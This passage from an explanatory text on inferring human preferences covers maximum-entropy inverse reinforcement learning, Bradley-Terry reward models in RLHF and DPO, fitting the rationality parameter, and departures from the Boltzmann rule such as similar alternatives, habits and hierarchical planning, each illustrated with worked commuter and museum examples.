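The number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length, so listing them all to find the expected counts is impractical when a task has many steps. Ziebart and colleagues instead use two passes through the states. For the museum visitor with β = 1, the backward pass starts by giving the hotel a weight of 1. At the station, walking has a weight of e⁻¹ = 0.368 and the shuttle e⁻² = 0.135, so the station's weight is their sum, 0.503. At the museum, the tram has a weight of e⁻⁰·⁵ = 0.607 and the bus e⁻¹ × 0.503 = 0.185. Dividing each action's weight by the total for its state gives the action's probability, so she takes the bus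 with probability 0.185 / 0.792 = 0.23. The forward pass then starts at the museum and uses these probabilities to compute the expected visits. On average, she reaches the station 0.23 times per trip and walks from it 0.17 times. Multiplying the expected visits by the features of each state gives the expected counts.

When transitions are deterministic, the likelihood has no local maxima lower than the global maximum, so the gradient steps cannot get stuck at one. When transitions are random, the method relies on an approximation that handles gambles incorrectly, as in the ferry example.

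Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to taxi drivers. They recorded 25 drivers in Pittsburgh for 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and represented the road network as an MDP with over 300,000 states and 22 features. They trained on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from only their starts and destinations.

| Model | Share of route distance predicted | Trips at least 90% right |
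|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann rule with optimal action values | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum-margin planning, an earlier method, searches for weights that make the demonstrated route better than any other by a clear margin. The gap between the last two rows is significant but small, and most of the improvement over the fastest route comes from learning the drivers' preferences with either version of the rule. The test measures how well each model predicts routes, but it cannot show whether the weights match what the drivers want, because a model whose weights treated a shared habit as a preference would predict the habit just as well.

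### The cost of planning for every candidate

Both algorithms spend nearly all their computing time on planning. PolicyWalk has to evaluate a policy for every proposal by solving one linear equation per state, and sometimes has to re-plan. It saves work by reusing the old policy, since a small change in the reward usually changes the best policy only slightly. Maximum-entropy IRL needs a backward and a forward pass for every gradient step, and for the taxi drivers it needed both passes for every destination. Ziebart and colleagues reduced the work by considering a smaller set of reasonably good routes.

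An observer can also compute the reward from the optimal action values, because R(s, a) is Q(s, a) minus the discounted value of the next state. Some later samplers therefore propose action values and compute the reward from them without planning. This works only if the human model uses optimal values. If it models someone who plans badly, the observer has to simulate the bad planning for each candidate reward.

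### Choices from different sets

A demonstration is only one kind of evidence about what a person wants. Someone might compare two robot trajectories, push a robot's arm aside or switch the robot off. Jeon and colleagues treat all of these as Boltzmann choices, and call the general scheme reward-rational choice. To apply it, the observer must specify the set of alternatives that the person chose from, and a grounding, which translates each alternative into robot trajectories. The probability of an alternative c is then proportional to

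exp(β × average reward of the trajectories that c stands for)

| Behaviour | Set of alternatives | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The trajectory itself |
| Comparison | The two trajectories on display | The trajectory itself |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's trajectory, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
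| Switching off | Switch off, or do nothing | The robot stays where it is, or carries on |

Under this scheme, switching off a robot counts as preferring a robot that stands still to one that continues, even though the act has no reward of its own in the MDP. If a person switches off a robot that is heading across a rug, the observer can infer that the rest of its trajectory would have been worse than stopping. If the person watches and does nothing, the observer has evidence that continuing is better than stopping.

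The observer assumes that different kinds of behaviour are independent given the reward and multiplies their probabilities, each with its own β. Jeon and colleagues add that a person's choice of how to intervene is also informative, because someone who presses the off switch chose not to make a gentle correction.

The observer needs to know which alternatives the person had. Comparisons list them explicitly, but with demonstrations the observer has to guess, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to a wrong inference. Suppose the commuter's bicycle had a puncture all week. He was then choosing only between the taxi and a thirty-minute walk, and with β = 2 he would take the taxi with probability 0.953 under reward A and 0.993 under reward B. Each ride favours B by 1.04 to 1, so five rides raise the probability of B to only 55 per cent. An observer who doesn't know about the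 puncture would calculate it as 99.4 per cent.

### Comparisons and the training of language models

With two alternatives, the Boltzmann rule becomes a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. Dividing the top and bottom of the rule by exp(βr₁) gives

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(βr₁) / (exp(βr₁) + exp(βr₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r₁ − r₂)))

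The last expression is the logistic function of the reward difference. It is the usual basis for reward models, which are neural networks that score a language model's responses. People read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train the network so that its scores make those choices probable, normally with β set to 1.

Suppose a reward model scores two explanations of how to descale a kettle at 1.2 and 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that an annotator prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e⁻⁰·⁸) = 0.69. If she does prefer it, the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37, and training raises the first score and lowers the second, with a gradient of size 0.31 on each. If she prefers the second, the loss is 1.17, and training raises the second score and lowers the first, with a gradient of size 0.69 on each. The size of the gradient is again the observed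 count minus the expected count, which for the second explanation is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69.

Adding the same number to both scores in this formula leaves the predicted probability unchanged, but doubling both scores raises it to 0.83. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the reward as "scale-free", which is true of its zero point but not of its unit.

A reward model's scores can take any scale, so setting β to 1 does little harm when all the annotators are equally consistent. If they are all careless, the network learns smaller differences between responses, and its scores represent β times the reward. Pooling careful and careless annotators is a bigger problem, because a single scale cannot fit both groups.

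In the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fine-tune a language model on good examples, then train a reward model on comparisons, and finally train the language model to score highly on it. A penalty, with weight λ, discourages the model from drifting far from its starting point. If π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives response y, the best policy under this penalty is

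π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ)

This is the formula Ortega and Braun derived for a person with limited processing capacity, with the starting model as the prior and λ in place of 1/β. Many papers also use β for this penalty weight, although it describes the machine's training, not the annotator's rationality.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) solves the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = λ log(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. That term cancels when two responses are compared, so the Bradley-Terry probability can be written using only λ and the language model probabilities π and π₀. DPO can therefore train the language model directly on the annotators' choices, without a separate reward model, but it still makes the same assumptions about how annotators choose. If λ is 0.5, and training has doubled the probability of the first response and halved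 that of the second, the implied reward difference is 0.5 × log 4 = 0.69, and the implied chance that an annotator prefers the first response is 2/3.

Raheja and Pochhi's survey (January 2026) still treats RLHF with the Bradley-Terry formula as the canonical method and as the basis of models such as GPT-4 and Claude, though it notes that annotators violate the formula's assumptions in practice. Four of the seven training methods it compares, including DPO, use Bradley-Terry as their preference model. The other three use a squared-error target, an odds ratio or a formula from prospect theory. The survey reports that DPO is simpler but overfits more easily, and that it needs comparisons covering every kind of response the model might learn to give. Methods that generate new responses during training need comparisons covering only the good responses, and they do better when the comparisons lack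 variety. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, lists the post-training of language models as a practical use of reinforcement learning. Both are academic surveys and give only indirect evidence of what the leading laboratories do now.

### Fitting the rationality parameter

The assumed β matters much more when the scale of the reward is fixed, or when several kinds of feedback share one reward. To fit β, one can give people a known reward and watch how well they pursue it. Suppose an experimenter asks the commuter to get home as fast as he can for twenty days, and he cycles on 14, takes the taxi on 5 and walks on 1. His average trip takes 12.25 minutes. The most likely β, about 1.5, is the one at which the Boltzmann rule predicts this average.

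When the reward is unknown, we cannot distinguish β from the reward's scale. Fixing the scale by convention, for example by requiring the squares of the reward's weights to add up to 1, makes it possible to estimate β and the reward together.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested how much a good estimate of β helps. The task was to cross a 10-by-10 grid of tiles in four colours, and the reward gave each colour a number. The 1,000 candidate rewards had a fixed scale and were few enough to calculate the posterior without sampling. The feedback consisted of demonstrations, comparisons or emergency stops, in which the person chooses when the robot should halt. They fitted β on four known rewards with five pieces of feedback each, then inferred an unknown reward from five more. They measured regret on a scale where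 0 is as good as knowing the true reward and 1 is as bad as acting at random.

With simulated people who followed the Boltzmann rule, the fitted β did about as well as the true one. Assuming β = 1 did much worse when the person was noisier than that. Underestimating β had little effect on regret. Ghosal and colleagues advise anyone without a good estimate to err on the low side, because a high β makes the observer overconfident, and each mistake the person makes then exponentially lowers the probability the observer assigns to the true reward.

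This advice is sound for noisy people, but part of the argument for it fails. Ghosal and colleagues claim that if the person never makes mistakes, the true reward is among the best-fitting ones, whatever β the observer assumes. Their proof omits the denominator of the Boltzmann rule. Suppose the commuter cares only about time and cycles every day. An observer who assumes β = 2 compares reward A with a reward C, which adds a penalty for taxis equal to twenty minutes a ride. Under A, the observer expects a taxi about one day in four, and each day without one favours C by 1.35 to 1. After five days he gives C a probability of 82 per cent. The error does no harm while the bicycle works, since cycling is the best choice under both rewards. When the bicycle has a puncture, the best choice under C is walking, which takes fifteen minutes longer than the taxi.

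Consistent with this, Ghosal and colleagues report in an appendix that underestimating β increased the error in the inferred reward, even though regret stayed low. An underestimate is therefore safer for choosing actions in familiar surroundings than for learning a reward to use elsewhere.

The value of β also affects which kind of feedback an observer should ask for. Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations are most informative at first and comparisons later, but they treated both as coming from people who make no mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons are more informative when β is low and demonstrations when it is high, even if the person is equally rational in both. A very noisy demonstrator can do many uninformative things, whereas a well-chosen comparison has only two possible answers, both informative.

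Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people, each of whom gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known rewards. They deliberately made demonstrating hard by having the marker move six times a second and keep sliding if the participant did not press a key. For each reward, they fitted β on the other four. Compared with β = 1, the fitted value significantly reduced regret for demonstrations (p = 0.02), and more clearly when the algorithm could choose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons alone (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The sample is small, and its 35 trials came from only seven people. Many of the errors were probably slips of the hand under time pressure, which resemble random noise more than a failure to plan does.

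Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that calibration also assumes people can be made to adopt a given reward. A participant may pursue points on a screen more or less carefully than something he cares about, and the β fitted on points would then be wrong for inferring what he himself wants.

To see whether fitting β could also compensate for systematic errors, they simulated people with three biases. Myopic people discounted later rewards too steeply, "extremal" people paid attention mainly to the most intense moments, and optimists or pessimists misjudged the chances of good outcomes. Fitting β helped with the first two. For demonstrators who were both myopic and extremal, average regret fell from 0.37 with β = 1 to 0.11 with the fitted value, compared with 0.05 for an observer who knew the biases exactly. Much of this gain came from not overestimating β, since assuming β = 0.5 for myopic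 demonstrators brought regret close to the fitted result.

Fitting β did not help with optimism. Ghosal and colleagues compared an extreme optimist's policy with the Boltzmann policies for a large sample of rewards, and every reward fitted about equally badly. With extreme myopia, every reward fitted about equally well. In both cases, the observer could not tell from the behaviour which reward was the true one.

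## Where people depart from the Boltzmann rule

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that random noise does not cover all the ways people fall short of the best choice, and that observers need richer models to infer what people value. People depart from the Boltzmann rule in several specific ways, and researchers have proposed changes to the formula to account for most of them.

### Similar alternatives

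Suppose a second taxi firm opens in the commuter's town, with the same cars, fares and journey times as the first. He cares only about time (reward A), and β is 2. Under the Boltzmann rule, he would cycle on 72 per cent of days and take a taxi on 27 per cent before the firm opened. Afterwards, he would cycle on 57 per cent and take a taxi on 42 per cent. Nothing that matters to him has changed, so a real commuter would probably cycle as often as before and divide his taxi rides between the two firms.

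The error follows from the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which keeps the odds of cycling against calling the first firm at 2.7 to 1 when a second firm is added. The second firm is as good as the first, so the rule gives it an equal share, most of which has to come from cycling. In reality, the new firm would take customers mainly from the old one, which would change those odds.

The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in 1960, in a review of Luce's book. He imagined a listener who chooses a Debussy quartet over a Beethoven symphony three times in five, whichever of two conductors recorded the symphony, and who is indifferent between the conductors. If all three records are on offer, Luce's axiom implies that he chooses Debussy only three times in seven. A second recording of the same symphony has turned a majority for Debussy into a minority. (Cundy and Filan credit Debreu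 with introducing the principle he was attacking.)

The mistake in the random-utility derivation is to assume that the hidden parts of the alternatives' utilities are independent. Rain, for example, makes both taxi firms more attractive. If their hidden parts are always equal, the firms tie every day and the taxis' combined share stays at 27 per cent.

Duplicates also distort the inferred reward. With one firm, each taxi ride favours reward B, which includes a liking for taxis, by 2.74 to 1. If the observer counts two firms, a ride favours B by 2.0 to 1. With ten firms the ratio falls to 1.23 to 1, and five rides would raise the probability of B to just 74 per cent. Cycling, which has no close substitute, becomes stronger evidence for A. With two firms, a day of cycling favours A by 3.7 to 1, up from 2.7.

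The problem is hard to avoid when the alternatives are whole trajectories, because a robot arm can follow countless slightly different paths to the same cup. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, propose dividing each alternative's weight by its total similarity to everything on offer, itself included:

P(a) ∝ exp(βQ(a)) / Σ s(a, b)

Here s(a, b) can be scaled to equal 1 for identical alternatives, and it falls towards 0 along a bell curve as their features diverge. With two identical taxi firms, the rule halves the weight of each, so the combined share of taxis stays at 27 per cent. If the firms' similarity were 0.5, that share would be 33 per cent. LESS stands for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections".

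To test LESS on people, Bobu and colleagues asked 77 online participants to choose a route around an obstacle on a grid. Forty of them could go left or right by equally short routes, and 47.5 per cent went left. The other 37 had the same route on the left but three similar ones on the right. For this group, the Boltzmann rule predicts that 23 per cent would go left, and LESS predicts 47.5 per cent. The actual share was 41 per cent, which differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS one. With only 37 people, the result is consistent with a true share of about 26 to 56 per cent, so extra routes may still attract some people.

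Whether LESS improves reward inference is less certain. With simulated demonstrators, Bobu and colleagues recovered the reward best when the observer's model matched the demonstrators', whether that was LESS or the Boltzmann rule. They then had twelve people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. These people's true rewards were unknown, so the researchers measured how much the inferred reward changed when the observer drew a different random sample of alternative paths. When the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop, LESS gave steadier answers from a single demonstration with samples of 10 to 100 paths, and neither model was steadier with 300 or more. When they pooled all twelve demonstrations, the Boltzmann rule was steadier. They suggest that demonstrations with few similar alternatives dominate a Boltzmann inference, and twelve demonstrations will usually include some of these.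 A steady answer can still be wrong, so the robot test does not show how accurate either model is.

LESS also requires the observer to know which features make two alternatives similar to the person choosing. If the commuter dislikes one of the taxi firms, he will not see its taxis as duplicates of the others.

### Repeated choices

The observer who became 99.4 per cent sure of reward B after five taxi rides treated each ride as a separate decision. Suppose instead that the commuter decided once, as carefully as he would for a single day, and then did the same thing every evening. The five rides would then provide only as much evidence as one, and the observer should give B a probability of 73 per cent.

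Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, apply the exponential formula to policies instead of trajectories:

P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of the policy)

A person draws one policy from this distribution and keeps to it, so earlier choices help predict later ones. Suppose the observer knows the commuter cares only about time. The Boltzmann rule gives a probability of 0.27 that the commuter takes a taxi on the sixth day, however many he has taken already. Under the policy distribution, that probability rises with each taxi he takes.

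How fast this probability rises depends on a base distribution, which describes how common each policy would be if rewards had no effect. The distribution's parameter α sets how consistent people are assumed to be. For example, if a person with three available actions has taken a taxi five times and rewards have no effect, the probability that they take one again is 5.2/5.6, or 0.93, with α = 0.2, the value Laidlaw and Dragan chose. With α = 1, it is 0.75.

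The formula weights a policy by its total reward, which changes what the observer can infer from a habit. Suppose the commuter chooses one way home for all five days and considers the total time he will lose. The gap between bicycle and taxi is then five times as large as for one day, and with β still at 2, his week of taxis favours reward B by 148 to 1, almost as much as five separate choices would. A habit is much weaker evidence than separate choices only if people give it less thought than its total effect deserves.

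There are far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network to generate them. The network takes in the current state and a list of random numbers (1,000 of them in the main experiments), and outputs a probability for each action. Each list corresponds to one complete policy. Training favors policies with a high total reward and keeps them varied by adding a penalty when a second network can tell them apart from policies drawn from the base distribution. Laidlaw and Dragan then sample 50,000 policies, run each one once, and train a sequence model on the resulting actions to predict the next action from the earlier ones. The procedure requires a known reward but no human data.

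Laidlaw and Dragan tested the predictions on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks make and deliver soup. Each recording covered about three minutes of play in one of three kitchens. The Boltzmann rule predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing, while the policy distribution did almost as well as a model trained to imitate other people's recorded games. Waiting accounts for part of the gap, because players stood still in most of the recorded steps. When Laidlaw and Dragan left those steps out, the Boltzmann rule did better, but still worse than the other two models.

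They also trained artificial cooks to work with a human partner. Cooks trained with partners from the policy distribution scored higher in all three kitchens than cooks trained with a Boltzmann-rational partner. The human partner in these tests was a program that imitated recorded players. Cooks that could remember their partner's earlier actions did about as well as those that could not, which is surprising if the benefit comes from adapting to a partner's habits. Practising with a wide variety of partners may have been enough to raise the scores.

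Laidlaw and Dragan expect that a better predictive model will also lead to better reward inference, but they left the test to later work.

### Errors that depend on the situation

People's choices may also be noisier in some states than in others. A driver can be careful on familiar streets and careless at a confusing roundabout. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces the single β with a function β(s) of the state, and makes a trajectory's probability proportional to the exponential of the sum of β(s) × reward over the states it passes through.

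As with a single β, an observer of one person cannot separate β(s) from the reward. Suppose a cyclist passes two junctions where the road on the right saves five minutes. She takes it 73 per cent of the time at the first junction and 62 per cent at the second. If every ten minutes of travel lowers her reward by 1 unit, her β may be 2 at the first junction and 1 at the second. Or her β may be the same at both, but she may mind a delay half as much at the second because the slower road there follows a river.

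Lerner's solution is to observe several people who share a reward but are careful in different places, then attribute what their behavior has in common to the reward and the differences to carelessness. This fails when everybody makes the same mistake in the same place. If a misleading sign delayed everyone at a junction, their behavior would look as if nobody minded a delay there.

The evidence for the model is preliminary. Lerner recovered the parameters of simulated people on a small grid. Lerner also designed further tests using Overcooked games played by 88 people, but did not run those tests.

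Errors can also shrink with experience. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe a person who applies the Boltzmann rule to their current estimate of the reward, which improves over time. The model assumes that the total error in these estimates over T choices grows more slowly than T, so the average error shrinks. If the total grows as the square root of T, the average error over 10,000 choices is a tenth of the average over 100. A β that rose over time would also make later choices more reliable, but the early mistakes would still be scattered at random around the best choice. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' model, someone who wrongly believes he likes westerns will keep choosing them until he learns otherwise. His late choices are better evidence of what he likes than his early ones, and an observer who weights them all equally will partly infer his old beliefs.

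### Judging by reward or by regret

Bradley-Terry, the Boltzmann rule for two alternatives, needs a number for each of the things a person compares. When people compare two clips of behaviour, researchers usually take the total reward in each clip. In *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* (2022), Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge clips by regret, which here means the reward lost during the clip compared with acting optimally:

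regret = best total from the start − (reward in the clip + best total from the end)

Three clips show the museum visitor, who cares only about time. The best she can do is −0.5 from the museum, by tram, and −1 from the station, on foot.

| Clip | Total reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Bus from museum to station | −1 | −0.5 − (−1 − 1) = 1.5 |
| Walk from station to hotel | −1 | −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0 |
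| Shuttle from station to hotel | −2 | −1 − (−2 + 0) = 1 |

The bus ride and the walk are equally good by total reward, but the walk is better by regret because it was the right decision at the station, while the bus was the wrong one at the museum. With β = 1, a judge who goes by regret prefers the walk 82 per cent of the time. The two models also rank the bus and the shuttle differently. A judge who goes by total reward prefers the bus clip 73 per cent of the time, while one who goes by regret prefers it 38 per cent of the time.

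If judges go by regret but the observer assumes they go by total reward, he will infer that ten minutes of walking are more pleasant than ten minutes on a bus. Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's choices between clips better than total reward did. But the observer must plan for every candidate reward to compute regret. A judge who really compared regrets would also need to know the best continuation from every point, so someone who had never heard of the tram would see nothing wrong with taking the bus.

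The distinction disappears when people compare two complete responses to the same prompt, as they do when training language models. Both responses start from the same state and nothing follows them, so the difference in regret is the difference in reward with its sign reversed.

### Annotators who disagree

Bradley-Terry also assumes that a single score for each response can explain every comparison. The log odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must then add up to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once.

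Suppose three annotators read a short, a detailed and a cautious explanation of how to descale a kettle. The first ranks them short, detailed, cautious; the second detailed, cautious, short; and the third cautious, short, detailed. Each annotator is consistent, but two of the three prefer short to detailed, two prefer detailed to cautious, and two prefer cautious to short. Under the Boltzmann rule, the log odds around this cycle must sum to zero. They sum to 3 log 2, or about 2.1, so no scores fit. If all three pairs are equally common in the data, the best-fitting scores are equal, and the reward model predicts a 50% chance of either choice for every pair.

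A single person can also produce such a cycle. Raheja and Pochhi attribute this to people judging different comparisons by different qualities, as when someone prefers one explanation for its brevity and another for its warnings.

Annotators' combined choices can depart from the Boltzmann rule even when they agree on the order. Suppose three responses have true scores of 0, 1 and 2. Half the annotators are careful, with β = 4, and half choose at random. Together they prefer the better of two neighbouring responses 74 per cent of the time. Based on that rate, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that they prefer the best response to the worst 89 per cent of the time. The real figure is 75 per cent, because the careful annotators are already almost always right about neighbouring responses and the rest still choose at random when the gap is wider.

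Raheja and Pochhi report a result by Qin and colleagues that an observer cannot identify the different types of annotator from pairwise comparisons alone and needs rankings of three or more responses. Another approach, Nash learning from human feedback, drops the scores and looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. In the kettle example, that policy gives each of the three explanations a third of the time.

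### What a Bradley-Terry fit recovers

Real annotators do not follow the Boltzmann rule exactly, but developers fit it to their choices anyway. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that with unlimited data the fit converges to the Bradley-Terry model closest to the real preferences. Closeness is measured by average relative entropy, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

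The result therefore depends on which pairs the developers collect. If they compare short with detailed and detailed with cautious, but never short with cautious, then scores of 2 log 2 for short, log 2 for detailed and 0 for cautious fit the data perfectly. The reward model then predicts that 80 per cent of annotators will prefer the short explanation to the cautious one, but two thirds of them actually prefer the cautious one.

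Pukdee and colleagues checked the theorem on synthetic comparisons among 16 items. They built one set of preferences that followed Bradley-Terry and another that did not but had the same closest Bradley-Terry fit. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were about equally close to this shared target in both cases. The predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the preferences followed Bradley-Terry and 6.6 when they did not, and the theory implies that more data cannot remove all of the larger error. Because the experimenters made both cases share a target, the test confirms where the fit converges but provides little evidence about how good that target is for real annotators.

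The theorem's companion result shows that Bradley-Terry is exactly right when, for a given prompt, the winning and losing responses are drawn independently. A developer can arrange this by taking winners from one generator and losers from another. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the formula may fit poorly when someone makes the winner by editing the loser, because the two responses are then dependent.

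Their test on real preference data suggests that the choice of comparisons matters a good deal. They trained the same simple reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested all four versions on one of them, UltraFeedback. The version trained on UltraFeedback ranked 82 per cent of test pairs correctly, and the others 74 to 78 per cent. Two of the other three datasets consist largely of safety comparisons, which have little in common with the general instructions in the test. The test labels came from another reward model rather than from people, so these figures do not measure the harm done by cycles in people's preferences or by disagreement between people.

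Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) study disagreement more directly in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. A reward model turns each response into a list of features and then scores the features. With few features, it must give some responses equal scores because it cannot distinguish them. Adding features helps it distinguish them but also exposes cycles in the preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no scores can fit. Dong and colleagues split the model's avoidable error into a part due to missing features and a part due to cycles. On synthetic preferences and on real ones about jokes and sushi, adding features reduced the first part and increased the second. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. The same split applies to DPO.

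Dong and colleagues conclude that richer features can make a reward model worse, but cycles alone cannot cause this. A model with extra features can still give the same scores as before, so its best achievable fit is at least as good. In the kettle example, the best fit is three equal scores whether or not the model can tell the short explanation from the cautious one. If the total error rises, the cause must be something else, such as imperfect training or the limits that Dong and colleagues' bound places on the rewards it covers. Their experiments do support the narrower claim that cycles make up a growing share of the remaining error as features improve.

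In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue for keeping the formula. One worry is that each response in a typical reward-modelling dataset appears in only one comparison, whereas public chatbot rankings that use Bradley-Terry have ample data, in one case 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network can still learn the preference probabilities, because it predicts scores from features that many responses share. Their proof assumes that the true reward varies smoothly with those features and that annotators follow Bradley-Terry.

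Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, since its purpose is to pick good ones. Bradley-Terry can do this even when its probabilities are wrong. With the mixture of careful and careless annotators, for example, a fit to all the pairs still ranks the three responses correctly. An ordinary classifier that learns to tell winning responses from losing ones can also order responses correctly, and Sun and colleagues offer it as a more flexible alternative.

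A developer who generates several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one only needs a reward model that ranks them correctly. In reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the size of the score differences also matters, because the best policy depends on it. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give two responses, their scores are 1.2 and 0.4, and the penalty weight is 0.5. Training should then make the first response about 5 times as likely as the second. If the reward model exaggerates the first score to 2.4, the ranking stays the same, but training should make the first response about 55 times as likely.

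## Hierarchical planners

A hierarchical planner chooses among known routines, such as taking a taxi or walking, and leaves the steps inside each routine for later. In *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning*, Tomov, Yagati and colleagues (2020) imagine someone in an office in Cambridge who craves ice cream from a shop in Lugo, Spain. Most people would think first of a flight and then of a taxi to the airport, and nobody would start by deciding which leg muscle to contract. Planning in routines takes much less computation, but a person who considers only familiar routines will sometimes miss a better way. An observer who assumes that the person compared every possible sequence of actions may then wrongly infer that they preferred the worse one.

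### What routines save and what they lose

A person who chooses among three actions at each of seven steps has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible sequences to compare. If one routine covers the first four steps and another covers the last three, the person can reach the same place with two decisions. Choosing among three routines each time leaves 3² = 9 combinations to compare.

To plan like this, a person needs to know roughly how each routine will end, how long it will take and how much reward it will bring. In *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control* (2014), Botvinick and Weinstein give the example of buying cinema tickets online, which might succeed 95 per cent of the time, fail 3 per cent of the time because the film has sold out, and fail 2 per cent because the website hangs. Someone who knows this can skip from the decision to its outcome without imagining each click.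 Skipping steps helps most when memory is poor. In one of their simulations, the planner had a one-in-ten chance of losing its place at each imagined step. At that rate, it would get through seven steps 48 per cent of the time and two jumps 81 per cent of the time.

Grouping places into regions saves work in the same way. In a city with 10,000 junctions, a planner without routines may have to examine all of them before setting off. If the planner divides the city into 100 neighbourhoods of 100 junctions each, it can first find a route through the neighbourhoods and then a way out of its current neighbourhood, examining at most 200 items. Tomov and colleagues calculate that with a billion places and nine levels of grouping, a planner could find its first steps with about 19 units of work and plan the rest on the way.

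The grouping leaves out detail, however. In Tomov and colleagues' model, the planner remembers only one crossing between each pair of neighbouring regions. Suppose a road bridge and a little-known footpath connect two neighbourhoods. Someone who remembers only the bridge will use it even when the footpath starts at her door. She may be taking the best route her routines allow even though a better one exists.

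Badly chosen routines can make learning slower than having no routines at all. Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, simulated agents that had to learn their way through four connected rooms. An agent with ready-made routines for reaching the doorways learned much faster than an agent with single steps only. An agent with routines for reaching the corners learned much more slowly than either.

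A longer route can even be a sensible choice once planning time counts. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, score each subgoal (an intermediate place to aim for) by

value of a subgoal = −(steps needed to reach it) − (time spent planning the way there)

and assume that people choose the sequence of subgoals with the highest total. They give the example of someone who walks from work to the post office by way of a familiar café. Suppose the quickest route takes 12 minutes but 6 minutes to work out, while the café route takes 15 minutes and 1 minute to work out. The café route wins by 16 minutes to 18. An observer who counts only the walking will wonder why she went 3 minutes out of her way, and may conclude that she likes passing the café.

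### Evidence that people plan this way

Solway and colleagues taught 40 people the layout of an imaginary town with ten locations. Participants never saw a map and learned only which three locations were next to each one. The town had two clusters joined by a single link. When asked where they would put a bus stop to speed up later deliveries, participants chose the two locations at the ends of that link 4.4 times as often as the others, after an adjustment for chance. In another experiment, 35 people solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. Some of its problems have two equally short solutions, one of which crosses fewer boundaries between regions of the puzzle. Seventeen people mostly used that solution, and seven mostly used the other.

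These choices had no disadvantage, since the bus stops were well placed and the two solutions were equally short. Tomov and colleagues tested whether people would also accept a longer route. They taught people a virtual subway network and gave 78 of them repeated practice trips that encouraged an unhelpful grouping of the stations. On a new trip, 53 of the 78 set off along the longer of two routes. People who had practised on random trips showed no such preference. Participants received a fixed fee, so they had a reason to finish quickly. The researchers recorded only the first move of the new trip, but the result held in a later experiment in which participants could see the whole network, so it is hard to explain that move as ignorance of the map.

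Their choice of the longer route is also hard to explain with the Boltzmann rule. If these people wanted only to make as few stops as possible, the rule would predict that at least half of them would take the shorter route, for any non-negative β. An observer using the rule would have to infer that they liked something about the longer one.

Correa and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 806 people and 30 different networks. After some practice, participants named the places they would use as subgoals. Their answers best matched betweenness centrality, a simple measure of how often a place lies on the shortest routes between other places. This measure closely tracks the subgoals that the researchers' scoring rule favours for one standard search method. But the named subgoals were only weakly related to the routes people took. Where several routes were equally short, participants had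 taken one through the place they later named as a subgoal 75 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent expected by chance. People who named subgoals more often also tended to take shorter routes, and by the second half of practice, 79 per cent of the longer trips were as short as possible. This suggests that planning by subgoals usually works well in small networks, and that detours like those of the 53 subway travellers are probably the exception.

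Brain imaging also suggests that people plan hierarchically. In *Neural Mechanisms of Hierarchical Planning in a Virtual Subway Network* (2016), Balaguer, Spiers and colleagues found that activity in two frontal regions rose with how demanding it was to represent a plan as a series of subway lines and changes. In *Computational basis of hierarchical and counterfactual information processing* (2025), Ramadan, Tang and colleagues investigated which limits lead people to use hierarchical strategies. Artificial neural networks behaved like the study's participants only when the networks had little parallel processing, a limited ability to reconsider earlier decisions, and a noisy working memory.

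Most of this evidence comes from small, artificial tasks. In *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, a review of the field, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026) treat planning in subtasks as one of several ways people may simplify a problem. Another is to leave irrelevant details out of their mental picture of it. The researchers also note that nobody yet has a step-by-step theory of how people plan in chess.

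### Options and the commuter's forgotten bicycle

Researchers in reinforcement learning call a routine an option. Formally, an option has three parts:

- a set of states in which the person can start it;
- a policy, which gives the probability of each action while the option is running;
- a stopping rule α(s), which gives the probability that the option ends on reaching state s.

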